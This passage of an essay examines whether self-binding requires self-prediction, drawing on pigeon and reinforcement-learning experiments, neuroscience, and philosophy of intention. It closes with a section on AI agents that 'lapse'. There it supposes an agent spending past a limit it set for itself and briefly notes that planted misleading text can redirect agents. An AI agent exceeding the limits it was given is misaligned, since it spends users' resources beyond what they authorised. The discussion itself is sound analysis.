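A person writing a directive needs to expect that in certain circumstances she will refuse treatment she now wants, but she doesn't need to know how steeply she discounts the future. She bases this expectation on earlier episodes. One of the Dutch patients said, "I learned more every time I got ill," and explained that after each episode she could add detail, such as which drugs she tolerated. Memory alone can mislead, as it did the gym members who forgot the days they had missed, but patients can also draw on what clinicians and relatives saw during an episode.

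The same patient's sister once telephoned to say that things were going badly. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. She had been present the last time and recognised the signs. She predicted the episode better than the staff did, and perhaps better than the patient did, since an episode can impair the judgement needed to notice it. The directive allows for this by naming people to contact.

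Past episodes are still an imperfect guide to future ones. One psychiatrist worried that a patient's next psychosis would differ slightly from the one she had planned for, or that her chosen drug would be unavailable, and that clinicians would then have to apply for an ordinary court order. Someone who has had only one episode knows even less about which signs matter. If she writes a directive at all, she has to rely mostly on what others tell her, as Odysseus relied on Circe's warning about the Sirens.

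## Can animals and simple learning systems bind themselves without predicting themselves?

Unlike a patient who has had only one episode, a pigeon can't ask others what to expect of itself, and it presumably has no beliefs about its own weaknesses. Yet some pigeons, and some computer programs that learn by trial and error, will remove a temptation before it arrives. If they do this without predicting their own choices, self-binding does not require self-prediction.

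### Pigeons that close off an option

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, offered pigeons two seconds' access to grain at once or four seconds' access after a four-second wait. The birds always took the smaller reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two paths. The first led, after T seconds, to the same pair of options. The second led, after the same T seconds, to only the larger reward, with its four-second wait. When T was short, the pigeons chose the first path and then the smaller reward, but when T was long, they chose the second path and got the larger one.

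A hyperbolic discount curve predicts this switch. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* cites an estimate that food loses 75 per cent of its value for pigeons in the first second of delay, which corresponds to k = 3 per second. At the moment of choice, the smaller reward is worth 2 and the larger one 4/(1 + 3 × 4) = 0.31. Ten seconds earlier, the smaller reward is worth 2/31 = 0.065 and the larger one 4/43 = 0.093. The two are equal when T, the time before that choice, is 4 − 1/k, or about 3.7 seconds. Under this formula, T is less than four seconds however steeply a bird discounts, so even a very impatient pigeon should prefer the restricted path if it chooses early enough.

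Ainslie (1974), in *Impulse control in pigeons*, gave pigeons a key that delivered a little food immediately if they pecked it and more food later if they didn't. Most pecked it on more than 95 per cent of trials. He then let them peck a key of another colour beforehand, which prevented the tempting option from becoming available. Three of the ten pigeons consistently pecked this earlier key. They did not peck it when it had no effect on the later option, so they were not pecking it just because it was a coloured key. The other seven never learned to use it, but Ainslie argued that the fact that any pigeons learned to do so supported a theory in which preferences change as rewards get closer.

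The early key and the restricted path both work like locks. Green and Rachlin (1996), in *Commitment using punishment*, tested a penalty instead. They adjusted the rewards until pigeons preferred the smaller-sooner reward to the larger-later one, and preferred either to the smaller-sooner reward followed by a long blackout. The birds then chose between two paths. Both led to a choice between the smaller and larger rewards, but on one path a blackout followed the smaller reward. The further ahead the birds chose, the more they preferred the path with the penalty. Occasionally a pigeon took that path, chose the smaller reward anyway and sat through the blackout, as some of John's savers signed a contract and then paid the fine.

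A pigeon can also commit itself more loosely. In Siegel and Rachlin's *Soft commitment* (1995), four pigeons preferred the smaller reward when a single peck earned it. When a reward took 31 pecks, the birds achieved self-control by persisting with the run of pecks they had begun, though they could switch keys partway.

### How trial and error could produce binding

Suppose that each of Rachlin and Green's two paths starts with a key of a different colour. When a pigeon pecks the open path's key, it gets two seconds of grain after T seconds, because it always takes the smaller reward when it reaches the choice. When it pecks the restricted path's key, it gets four seconds of grain after T + 4 seconds. Over many trials, each key acquires a value from the food that has followed it. If T is long, the restricted path's key has the higher value, and the pigeon pecks it.

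*The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* explains how food can reinforce an earlier act. A signal that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding itself, and can then reinforce whatever the animal did to produce it. A simulated animal learned to wait before taking food in this way. It rarely waited at first because waiting brought no immediate reward, but it sometimes did so by chance, got the better reward, and gradually came to wait most of the time.

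The pigeon needs no belief about what it will do at the later choice. It would learn the same values if a machine delivered the smaller reward at the end of the open path and the bird had no choice to make. This account may also explain why seven of Ainslie's birds failed, since a pigeon that rarely pecks the early key has little chance to learn what follows.

### A program that learns to bind itself

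Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010), in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, tested whether this kind of learning is enough. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The program keeps a value V for each situation it can be in, meaning the total discounted reward it has come to expect from there. When it moves from situation x to situation y after a delay d, it calculates an error:

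error = γ^d × (R + V(y)) − V(x),

where R is any reward it received on the way and γ is its discount factor. It then adds a tenth of the error to V(x). After many rounds, the stored values settle close to the discounted rewards that the program actually obtains.

With a single γ, the program discounts exponentially and never has a reason to bind itself. Kurth-Nelson and Redish therefore compared four published ways of making such a program discount hyperbolically. In one of them, a single learner applies the hyperbolic formula to each stretch of waiting. In the running example, it values the later choice at 6, because it takes the 6 units when it gets there. It values the situation with only the 10 units at 10/2 = 5, because they are still a day away. Five days earlier, it divides both values by 1 + 5, getting 1 for the open path and 0.83 for the binding one, so it keeps the open path. A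 learner with a true hyperbolic curve would divide the 10 by 7, get 1.43, and bind itself. This one fails because it stored only the value 5, not the size and delay of the reward behind it. Two other methods, which keep track of the average reward, discount hyperbolically only when there are no choices along the way, so they fail too.

The method that succeeds comes from the same researchers' earlier paper, *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009). It runs many simple learners side by side, a thousand in the main simulation, with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each learns its own value for every situation, and the program chooses according to the average. The average of γ^D over all factors between 0 and 1 is

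∫₀¹ γ^D dγ = 1/(1 + D),

which is the hyperbolic curve with k = 1. The table applies this to the running example, with the value of the 6 units first.

| Learner | When the 6 units are immediate | Five days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Daily factor 0.5 | 6 against 5 | 0.19 against 0.16 |
| Daily factor 0.9 | 6 against 9 | 3.54 against 5.31 |
| Average of all learners | 6 against 5 | 1 against 1.43 |

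The impatient learner always prefers the 6 and the patient one always prefers the 10. A five-day delay reduces the value of either reward by 97 per cent for the impatient learner but by only 41 per cent for the patient one, so patient learners dominate the average when the choice is far off. The program's overall preference therefore reverses as the choice gets closer, although no individual learner's preference changes.

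In the main simulation, the program could choose between 10 units after one time step and 50 units after 50 steps. It could also bind itself 100 steps before that choice by removing the option of the smaller reward. Once its values had settled, it took the smaller reward about 84 per cent of the time when it had a free choice (a ratio of 5.2 to 1), but bound itself about 70 per cent of the time when it could (2.3 to 1).

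### What the learner has to represent

To learn to bind itself, the program has to distinguish three situations: the early choice, the later choice with both rewards, and the later situation with only the larger reward. It also needs experience of both paths, and each of its learners needs a separate value for each situation. The program stores no estimate of how likely it is to take the smaller reward.

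Kurth-Nelson and Redish supplied the three situations themselves, but a person or animal has to discover that binding is possible. In a later review, *Don't Let Me Do That!* (2012), they call the question of how the brain does this very important and poorly explored, and suggest that telling someone about binding might help. Some people may not bind themselves because it has never occurred to them that they could remove the tempting option, and an economist may wrongly conclude that they fail to foresee their lapses.

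The model also predicts who will bind. Impatient learners keep the option open when the delay between binding and temptation is short, but their preference for binding rises steeply as the delay grows. Patient learners hardly respond to the delay and have at most a mild preference for binding. The most impulsive learners therefore show the strongest overall demand for binding, whereas the field experiments on people found no consistent link between present bias and accepting a contract. The reward for waiting also matters in the model, and Kurth-Nelson and Redish infer that an addict is more likely to bind himself for the sake of his health or family than for the money he would save on drugs.

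They also used two people's measured discount curves to predict whether each would bind six days before a choice between $100 at once and $150 a day later. The model predicts that one would bind and the other would avoid it, even though their best-fitting hyperbolic curves were almost the same. The predictions differ because the two people's measured curves retain different amounts of value at long delays, which a single fitted k can hide. The review gives no binding choices by these two people to compare with the predictions.

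The model describes habit learning, and Kurth-Nelson and Redish leave open whether people bind themselves in the same way. If habit learning alone produces binding, then binding can happen "without conscious anticipation of a preference reversal". Alternatively, a slower planning system may predict that the habitual system will choose the smaller reward, and act first to prevent that. Kurth-Nelson and Redish wrote in 2012 that nobody knew how much binding depends on insight.

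### Binding and resisting in the human brain

Crockett, Braams and colleagues (2013), in *Restricting Temptations*, ran the same experiment with 58 men in Cambridge and 20 in Amsterdam, and measured the Amsterdam group's brain activity with a scanner. The rewards were pictures of women in lingerie and swimwear, which each man had rated beforehand. He could see a picture he liked a little immediately, or one he liked more after about 4, 7 or 10 seconds. Every trial lasted 19 seconds, so choosing the immediate picture saved no time.

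The men faced this choice in four forms:

- In the willpower task, they had to wait for the better picture while the other stayed available.
- In the choice task, they picked one picture at the start and could not change their minds.
- In the precommitment task, they could remove the lesser picture before the wait.
- In the opt-out task, they could say that they would wait, but could still take the lesser picture at any time.

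In both cities, the men got the better picture more often in the precommitment task than in the willpower or opt-out task. Those who gave in most in the willpower task gained most from binding. Part of that link comes from the calculation, because Crockett and colleagues measured the gain against an average that included the willpower task.

Resisting and binding involved different parts of the brain. While the men waited with the lesser picture on offer, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the inferior frontal gyrus and the posterior parietal cortex were more active. Earlier studies had linked these areas to self-control. When the men made a binding choice, the lateral frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, was more active than when they made the same choice without being bound by it. This area showed no significant response to resisting. It was also more active for binding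 than for the ordinary choice task, but that difference was not reliable, perhaps because an irrevocable choice of the better picture is itself a commitment.

Crockett and colleagues suggest that the frontopolar cortex assesses whether binding is worthwhile, partly using knowledge of one's own self-control. Other studies had linked the area to judging one's own performance and to imagining alternatives. But because the area has several functions, its activity doesn't show which one a person is using. During binding choices, the men with weaker willpower also had more activity in areas that track expected reward. Self-knowledge could explain this, but a higher learned value for the binding option could explain it equally well, since the men had practised all the tasks before the experiment and then repeated each one 42 times.

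Stimulation experiments test whether the frontopolar cortex helps to cause binding. Soutschek and colleagues (2017) reported that a weak electric current over this area made people more willing to bind themselves, in a task that also used erotic pictures, but had no effect on non-binding decisions. Wang, Li and colleagues followed this up in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) over the Frontopolar Cortex (FPC) Alters the Demand for Precommitment* (2021), with 270 students and real money. A student might choose between 20 yuan the next day and 55 yuan in 32 days. One third of the students received a current that usually makes brain tissue more excitable, one third the opposite current, and one third a sham treatment. The first group committed to the larger sums more often and the second group less often, but Wang and colleagues report this effect for a loose commitment, which students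 could freely abandon.

This is only a partial replication, because participants could freely abandon the commitment. That makes it close to the opt-out task, which Crockett and colleagues used as their non-binding comparison and in which Soutschek and colleagues found no effect. The smaller sum also came a day later, so it was less tempting than a picture on the screen.

*Frontopolar theta oscillations link metacognition with prospective decision making* comes closer to testing self-knowledge. Its researchers strengthened a slow brain rhythm in the same area with an alternating current, and participants became better at judging their own uncertainty about choices between sums of money. The current also made their decisions to bind more sensitive to the risk of a preference reversal, but the researchers calculated that risk from each person's discount curve and did not ask participants for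 predictions. Not all such experiments involve failures of will. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, a simple model without such failures explained every participant's choices about waiting better than a more complex model that allowed for them.

### Is a learned value already a self-prediction?

One could reply that the pigeon does predict itself, in a rudimentary way. The open path has a low value only because the bird takes the smaller reward at the end of it. If the bird learned to wait, the value would rise. The stored value therefore contains information about the bird's future choices and guides its behaviour, and it is not obvious that a prediction has to do more than this.

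The value depends on the pigeon's choices but doesn't represent them as choices. In the running example, the open path has a value of 1 five days ahead, and so would a path on which a machine always handed over the 6 units. A learner that stores only this number cannot work out whether it will lapse or how large a fine would stop it. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's program also stores values for the two rewards at the later choice, and could work out from them which it is likely to take, but it doesn't use them until it reaches that choice. Self-prediction in the sense used so far, a belief about what one will choose, requires working this out in advance.

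An experiment could distinguish binding by learned value from binding by self-prediction by changing how the learner chooses while leaving the rewards the same. Experimenters would first train a pigeon on both paths until it regularly does a little extra work, such as a few more pecks, to take the restricted one. They would then train it at the later choice alone, lengthening the delay before the larger reward in small steps, until it reliably waits. Finally, they would return it to the early choice. The pigeon would no longer need the restricted path, but nothing would have lowered the value it learned for that path or raised the value of the other. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* explains that this kind of learning adjusts to a change only gradually. The pigeon should therefore keep doing the extra work until it has tried the open path several times. A learner that predicts its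 later choice should stop on the first trial.

The same test would work on people, and the experiments on foresight already include a rough version of it. Reminders of past behaviour changed demand for commitment among Breig and colleagues' students and Carrera and colleagues' gym members. Neither group had lapsed again in the meantime, although the reminders may have refreshed old memories. A learned value should not change just because someone reads about her own behaviour, so at least some people seem to use an explicit forecast.

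Trial and error also can't explain anyone who binds himself before his first lapse, as Odysseus did.

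## Can people keep a plan by resolving instead of predicting?

The pigeons in the last section bound themselves without predicting their own choices. Several philosophers think people can often keep a plan without doing either. On their view, a woman who decides to wait for the 10 units doesn't have to predict what she would choose if she reconsidered the 6 units, because she doesn't intend to reconsider them.

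### Plans, rules and later regret

Much of this view comes from Bratman, who objected to Ainslie that a precedent is evidence of what one will do but not a reason to do it. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons why people settle on plans in advance. They have too little time and attention to reason from scratch each time they act. They also have to coordinate today's actions with tomorrow's and with other people's, which requires them to predict reliably what they will do, even though they understand little about how their minds produce their actions.

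In Strotz's consistent planning, people forecast their future choices before settling on a plan. For Bratman, they can decide first and base the forecast on the decision. A woman who has decided to take the early train on Friday can tell a colleague that she will be at the ten o'clock meeting, without consulting her record of keeping such plans. Her prediction is only as reliable as her decisions are stable, so it matters that she doesn't reopen them too readily.

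Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, tests that stability with an example of temptation. A diner enjoys wine with dinner and likes to work afterwards. For dinners in general, she ranks one glass above two, because a second glass undermines her work, so she has a policy of drinking one. With the bottle on the table, she ranks two glasses above one, for tonight only. Philosophers commonly judge whether an act is rational by the person's ranking at the time of acting, and by that standard she should drink the second glass. Bratman offers two arguments that she may reasonably refuse it.

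Bratman's account begins with the benefits of leaving plans alone. He thinks a plan keeps some protection even when a diner reconsiders her policy of stopping at one glass. The burden of proof is then on changing the policy, as long as she has no reason to distrust how she arrived at it. A clear preference for a second glass normally meets that burden, and sticking to the policy regardless would be what he calls policy worship. But she knows that she will regret the second glass if she drinks it and be glad if she refuses. Since a planner identifies with her own later point of view, the regret she expects discredits the preference she has at the table.

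His second argument is that the one-glass policy has a better claim than the wish for a second glass to count as her own point of view. The policy organises her thinking and her evenings over a long time, while the wish governs only the next few minutes. Bratman doesn't say exactly how the two arguments fit together.

The running example is a similar case. When the 6 units are immediate, the person with β = 0.55 prefers them to the 10, but a day later she will wish she had the 10. *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014) defends sticking to the plan in such cases, partly because of this expected regret, provided that no relevant new information has come in. To use this argument, she has to predict that she would regret taking the 6, which she can do without knowing whether she will take them.

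Regret is not always a reliable guide, since the prize-winners who chose a massage over cash expected to regret being thrifty. *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* (Hinchman 2017) focuses on a narrower kind, regret at having trusted an intention that didn't deserve it. For Hinchman, an intention is stable when the person expects it to keep representing her until she has carried it out. This self-trust partly takes the place of a forecast, though nobody reaches it by estimating probabilities.

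### Refusing to reconsider

Bratman's arguments help a diner who is already deciding whether to drink the second glass. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, thinks she should try not to consider it at all.

Holton imagines a man who eats meat although he believes he should give it up. We call him weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop, but if he cheerfully admits that he never meant to, his behaviour seems odd rather than weak-willed. Holton concludes that weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution because of the very desires it was meant to withstand. Some revisions are reasonable, and someone who resolves for fun to go two days without water, then becomes extremely thirsty after one, is stubborn if she continues.

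Anyone who makes a resolution in this sense has already predicted that she will be tempted, but she need not have predicted whether she will give in.

In Holton's sense, to reconsider a resolution is to suspend it while weighing the options again. This is hard to do safely under strong temptation, and he compares it to removing the bolts from a sluice to feel the force of the water. But not thinking about the resolution at all won't work for a smoker in her first week of quitting, because she lights up automatically and has to watch for cigarettes to stop herself. She needs to remind herself of the resolution, and perhaps of her reasons for it, without calling it into question.

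Holton argues that people can avoid reopening a decision, even though trying to suppress a thought tends to make them dwell on it, because reopening a decision is more like doing a sum than having a thought. Almost anyone can refrain from doing a long multiplication, since it takes several steps in a fixed order, whereas nobody told "don't think of the number two" can comply. Similarly, a smoker may be able to stop deliberating before she has built a case for smoking a cigarette, even if she may not be able to keep the idea of it out of her mind.

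Holton's evidence comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel, who offered young children one cookie at once or two if they waited for an adult to return. Children who could see either reward gave up much sooner. Those who succeeded mostly distracted themselves by covering their eyes, singing or making up games, and one fell asleep. Now and then a child quietly repeated the plan ("I'm waiting for the two cookies"). Holton thinks that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider, but the results don't rule out that it simply made them hungrier.

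Holton also argues that will-power is a separate faculty, and he agrees with Baumeister that it works like a muscle. He relied on experiments in which people who had just controlled themselves in one task gave up sooner on the next. That evidence has weakened since Hagger and colleagues (2016) coordinated a replication in 23 laboratories and found an average effect close to zero. Holton himself pointed out that the claim about reconsidering doesn't depend on those experiments.

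Resolutions also raise a philosophical difficulty. A young smoker has good reason to quit soon but no special reason to quit today. This morning's cigarette is harmless if she has resolved to stop next week, but smoking it seems unreasonable if she has resolved to stop today. Her resolution alone appears to make it unreasonable, yet people can't give themselves a reason to do something merely by intending to do it. Holton answers that her resolution is a reason against reopening the question. If she reopens it anyway, the resolution becomes one consideration among many and may well be outweighed.

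Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009) gives the example of someone defending a ship. His instruments show an attack coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. If he calculated its exact position, he would need only one missile. But he expects more attacks and can't spare the attention, so he decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. If he stopped to reconsider then, he might do the calculation and change his mind. The decision is still sensible because he has good reason not to reconsider.

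The example is evidence against the principle that nobody should form an intention she would rightly revise if she reconsidered it. Holton keeps a weaker principle, that nobody should form an intention she ought to reconsider and revise. The person with β = 0.55 knows that she would take the 6 if she weighed the two rewards at the last moment, so under the stronger principle she can't sensibly intend to wait. The weaker principle allows her to, unless she has a good reason to weigh them again.

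Liberman (2016) objects in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that this moves the problem up a level. In Holton's later account, a resolution combines an intention to abstain with a second intention not to let temptation change the first. Liberman argues that temptation can undo the second as easily as the first. The worry is serious because, on Holton's own view, which Liberman quotes, temptation normally works by changing a person's judgement of what is best. Someone who has come to think that tonight is an exception will probably also think that reconsidering tonight is fine. Holton needs the refusal to reconsider to be a habit, because anyone who stops to decide whether to reconsider has already begun reconsidering.

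A resolver also needs some confidence in herself. Holton concedes that a smoker has little motive to refuse a cigarette, even if she has the will-power, unless she believes that refusing it will lead her to refuse others. He rejects Ainslie's view that this belief explains all of self-control, partly because many smokers quit only after several failed attempts and so have little reason to think that one lapse would ruin everything. But on his own account, too, a pessimistic prediction can make a resolution fail.

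### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The philosopher Edward McClennen directly compared resolving and predicting in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A myopic chooser takes each decision as it comes. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and plans around them, as Strotz's consistent planner does. A resolute chooser fits her present choice to the plan she adopted earlier.

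An earlier case shows how they differ. The day before the choice between 6 and 10 units, someone offers the person with β = 0.55 an immediate 4 units if she gives up both. The last column shows what each course of action is worth to her on that first day.

| Chooser | The offer of 4 units | The next day | Units received | Worth on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Refuses, expecting to wait for the 10 | Takes the 6 | 6 | 3.3 |
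| Sophisticated | Accepts, foreseeing that she would take the 6 | No choice left | 4 | 4 |
| Resolute | Refuses, having decided to wait for the 10 | Waits | 10 | 5.5 |

The resolute chooser does best, and she needs no commitment device. The sophisticated chooser could match her only by making the 6 unavailable in advance. McClennen argues that this holds generally, since resolute choosers avoid the same traps as sophisticated ones while giving up less.

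The dispute is over the second day, when the offer of 4 has gone and the resolute chooser values the 6 above the 10. A woman with the same tastes who had only just arrived at this choice would take the 6. Standard decision theory treats the two women alike, because nothing in the past can change what their options are worth. McClennen disagrees, holding that what it is rational to choose can depend on the plan the choice belongs to. *Bratman on Intending*, a student essay by Alberts, describes Bratman's theory as a middle way between McClennen's view, which makes it too hard to change course when one's ranking changes, and sophistication, which can't explain why a person should sometimes keep to a plan she no longer prefers. Asking what she would regret is meant to show when she should keep to the plan and when she should change course.

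McClennen's comparison assumes that the resolute chooser keeps her resolution. If she isn't sure that she will, refusing the 4 units is a gamble, worth 5.5 if she waits and 3.3 if she lapses. She should refuse them only if her chance of waiting is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. If the offer were 5 units, her chance of waiting would have to be above about 77 per cent. She can leave out the forecast only when it makes little difference. Even if she is 90 per cent sure she will wait, a lock that guarantees it is worth up to 0.22 units to her.

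### Can a person intend what she expects not to do?

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) introduced the standard test of what an intention can achieve alone. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will reach your bank account in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You keep it even if you don't drink the toxin.

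You would happily accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will change nothing, so you will have no reason to drink. If you see this at midnight and plan to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink. Your son suggests a commitment device, such as an agreement to give all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin. That would work, but the contract forbids it, along with hypnosis and hired killers. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, because reasons for acting limit intention much as evidence limits belief.

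Philosophers disagree about whether drinking the toxin is rational. Holton describes one camp as holding that if gaining the money requires you not to revise your intention, it is rational not to revise it. McClennen's resolute chooser likewise forms the intention and drinks. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) rejects the argument that you can intend to drink because drinking is rational, though it calls this arguably the most popular approach among philosophers. Bratman thinks drinking would be irrational. His regret test supports this view, because if you drank, you would regret it that evening, knowing you would have been a millionaire either way.

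Holton thinks that if you reconsider in the afternoon, you should certainly change your mind, but that it is less clear whether you should reconsider at all. He thinks the puzzle unsettles people because it brings two good habits into conflict, dropping plans that have lost their point and keeping resolutions when they become unpleasant. He imagines a world where a perverse god gives the necessities of life only to people who intend to undergo pointless suffering afterwards. Parents there would rightly bring up their children never to reopen such decisions. Favours in our world work in a similar way. If you help me first, I have nothing left to gain by helping you back, so neither of us benefits unless people like me keep their word without recalculating.

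The toxin puzzle has limited bearing on lapses. In the puzzle, you expect at midnight that you won't drink the toxin, because you will have no reason to. Someone who plans to wait for the 10 units will still have a reason to wait the next day, even if she gives it too little weight then. Kavka's limit therefore doesn't stop her from intending to wait, though her own poor record might.

### Resolving against the odds

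A smoker who has quit and relapsed four times resolves never to smoke again. If she believes she will succeed, she seems to be ignoring the evidence, but if she believes she will fail, it is unclear how her resolution is more than a hope. Most of Giné's smokers failed, although they were confident when they signed.

One reply is that people can intend to do something without expecting to succeed, as long as they aren't certain of failing. People do try things they will probably fail at. Holton argues for partial intentions in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A person holds a partial intention alongside another way of reaching the same end. The smoker can resolve to stop and also buy nicotine patches, just as someone planning to move a fallen tree by hand may also arrange to borrow a saw.

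The resolution also changes the odds. Her four failures are evidence about earlier attempts, and this attempt may differ because she has learned to avoid the pub or has picked a better date. That is a reasonable argument, but she probably made it before her fourth attempt too, and that attempt failed.

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić argues that when something is up to us, we shouldn't settle what we will do by consulting the evidence as an observer would. On his view, a smoker who sees that quitting is worthwhile and within her power may rationally decide to quit and believe that she will, even if most people who try to quit fail. He is partly right, because someone who only predicts what she will do has stopped deliberating about it. But his view would be bad advice for a smoker choosing between quitting alone and quitting with help. Confidence may help her refuse a cigarette,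 but she should still use the statistics to decide whether to buy nicotine patches.

### Professor Procrastinate

The same conflict arises when a person decides whether to take on a task. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*, describe Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, somebody less well qualified will review the book.

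Suppose his review would be worth 10 units, the substitute's 6, and no review 0. Jackson and Pargetter say he should decline, because accepting would in fact lead to no review. This position is called actualism, and it has the same structure as Strotz's consistent planning. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him and only his own conduct would keep him from completing it.

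Both answers have an awkward consequence. If the professor follows the possibilist's advice to accept and then behaves as usual, the book goes unreviewed. Actualism seems to let his unreliability excuse him from a duty that a more conscientious colleague with the same abilities would have. Jackson and Pargetter can answer that he also ought to accept and then write, so declining doesn't clear him of blame. The two sides then disagree about whether his procrastination is a fixed circumstance to plan around or a choice he can still make.

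Some later philosophers, such as Douglas Portmore, say the answer depends on what he can bring about now. If resolving today would lead him to write the review, that course is open to him and he should accept. If he would put it off whatever he resolved today, he should decline. This seems right to me as far as planning goes. It gives resolutions a role, but he still has to judge whether a resolution would hold. With the figures above, he should accept only if he thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that it would.

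A friend advising the professor can treat his procrastination as given, because the friend doesn't control it. The professor can't treat it quite that way while he is deciding, but he can take it as a warning. He could accept the review and send the editor a cheque to cash if it is late. If that threat got him to finish on time, actualists and possibilists would both tell him to accept.

### Naming the moment in advance

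Psychologists have studied a way to strengthen an intention that requires no view about rationality. The person adds a plan of the form "if situation X arises, then I will do Y", which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention. The goal "I want to drink less" names only a desired result, while "If the waiter offers a second glass, then I will ask for water" also specifies when and how to act. According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), such a plan creates a strong link between a cue and a response, so that the situation controls the action. The diner doesn't have to decide at the table, which is close to what Holton wanted from a resolution.

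Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which found that people with if-then plans did better than people without them by an average of 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65). The latest meta-analysis, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), covers 642 tests and finds effects from d = 0.27 to d = 0.66, depending on whether the outcome is a thought, a feeling or an action. If results follow a bell curve, the average planner does better than about 61 per cent of non-planners at the lower figure and about 75 per cent at the upper one.

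The effects were larger when the plan had the if-then form, when people were strongly motivated to reach the goal and when they rehearsed the plan. The researchers also sorted the plans by their content. Some cues name a time and place, and others name a point between two tasks. Some responses are to ignore something or say a phrase to oneself, and these come closest to resisting a temptation. Many other plans help people who would otherwise forget or miss the moment, so the overall figures shouldn't be read as the effect of if-then plans on cravings.

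To make an if-then plan, people have to predict their circumstances. The diner has to guess what will lead her to drink a second glass, and her plan about the waiter won't help if a friend pours it. She doesn't have to predict whether she would drink it without the plan. Knowing her own weak spots helps her choose the right cue, but she can also get one from a friend or a leaflet.

### Meeting fewer temptations

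People who seem strong-willed may resist temptation less often than others. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) had 205 adults report their desires on smartphones for a week, and collected nearly 8,000 reports. People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire described less conflict between their desires and their goals, and reported resisting desires less often. The reports alone don't show whether these people had arranged their days to avoid temptation or just wanted fewer things that were bad for them.

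Duckworth, Gendler and Gross (2016), in *Situational Strategies for Self-Control*, argue for arranging one's situation to make self-control easier. They describe an impulse as growing in stages, as a person enters a situation, notices something in it, interprets it and responds. She can act at any stage, by choosing or changing her situation, looking elsewhere, thinking about the temptation differently or suppressing her response. Acting early is generally easier because the impulse is still weak. Mischel's children who covered their eyes acted in the middle of the sequence, and Schelling's smokers who refused the wine acted near the start.

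Duckworth and other colleagues tested the idea in *A Stitch in Time* (2016). High-school students asked to change their surroundings, for instance by removing distractions, were more likely to meet their study goals over the following week than students asked to resist temptation directly or given no strategy. College students given the same advice also did better than their peers, partly because they felt less tempted. The students reported their own success, and a week is too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

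Changing the situation can be a commitment device, but it need not be. A student who leaves her phone in the next room can fetch it in ten seconds, so the distance hardly restricts her. Leaving it there helps because she doesn't see it. Like the diner, she has to forecast her circumstances. She has to expect the phone to be distracting, but she doesn't have to know whether she would have picked it up. If she always studies in a room without it, she may never think about the matter. Holton's example of the early-morning runner is similar. At first she has to force herself out of bed at six. After some weeks, she gets up when the alarm rings and goes out without considering staying in bed or forecasting anything.

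## Do AI agents lapse in ways that binding could prevent?

Holton's runner no longer has to recall her plan, but an AI agent built on a language model usually keeps its plan as text. Such an agent is a program that shows a language model a record of the task so far, which engineers call the context. The program carries out the action the model chooses, such as editing a file or buying a ticket, adds the result to the context and repeats. If the agent wrote "spend no more than $50" at the start, the model reads that line each time it chooses an action, but it may still choose to spend $60.

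An AI agent lapses when it departs from a plan or limit that it stated earlier and would still endorse. If an agent exceeds a spending limit, for example, researchers can test for endorsement by showing it the limit and the purchase side by side and asking whether the limit should have held. Overspending is not always a lapse, since the model may have added up the prices wrongly or the user may have raised the limit. Agents might lapse because they prefer rewards that come sooner, because a plan loses its influence during a long task, or because someone else puts misleading text in what they read.

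### Preferences between now and later

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how language models value delayed money. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it preferred $1,000 now or a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they worked out the sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum were $2,000 for a one-year delay, the delay would halve the value of money. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Among the models whose answers were consistent enough to fit a curve, the hyperbolic fit improved with model scale and the exponential fit got worse.

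Mazeika and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that larger models are more easily tempted, even though a hyperbolic curve can produce preference reversals. The $1,000 was always available now, so the experiment couldn't test whether a model would rank two sums differently when both were distant, as Kirby and Guastello's students did. More importantly, no reward gets closer during the experiment. The model receives no money and only answers "A" or "B" to a question about which state of the world it would prefer, so it doesn't face an immediate temptation like that of a smoker with cigarettes in her pocket.

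A model could also produce a hyperbolic curve without being impatient. It learned from text by people, who often choose this way, and it may treat distant payments as less certain, as Ross thinks animals do. When it chooses for someone who can borrow and lend, Ramsey's point applies and only the market interest rate should matter. In *EconEvals* (2025), models make this kind of choice for a user, between $100 now and another sum later, and their answers imply an annual interest rate.

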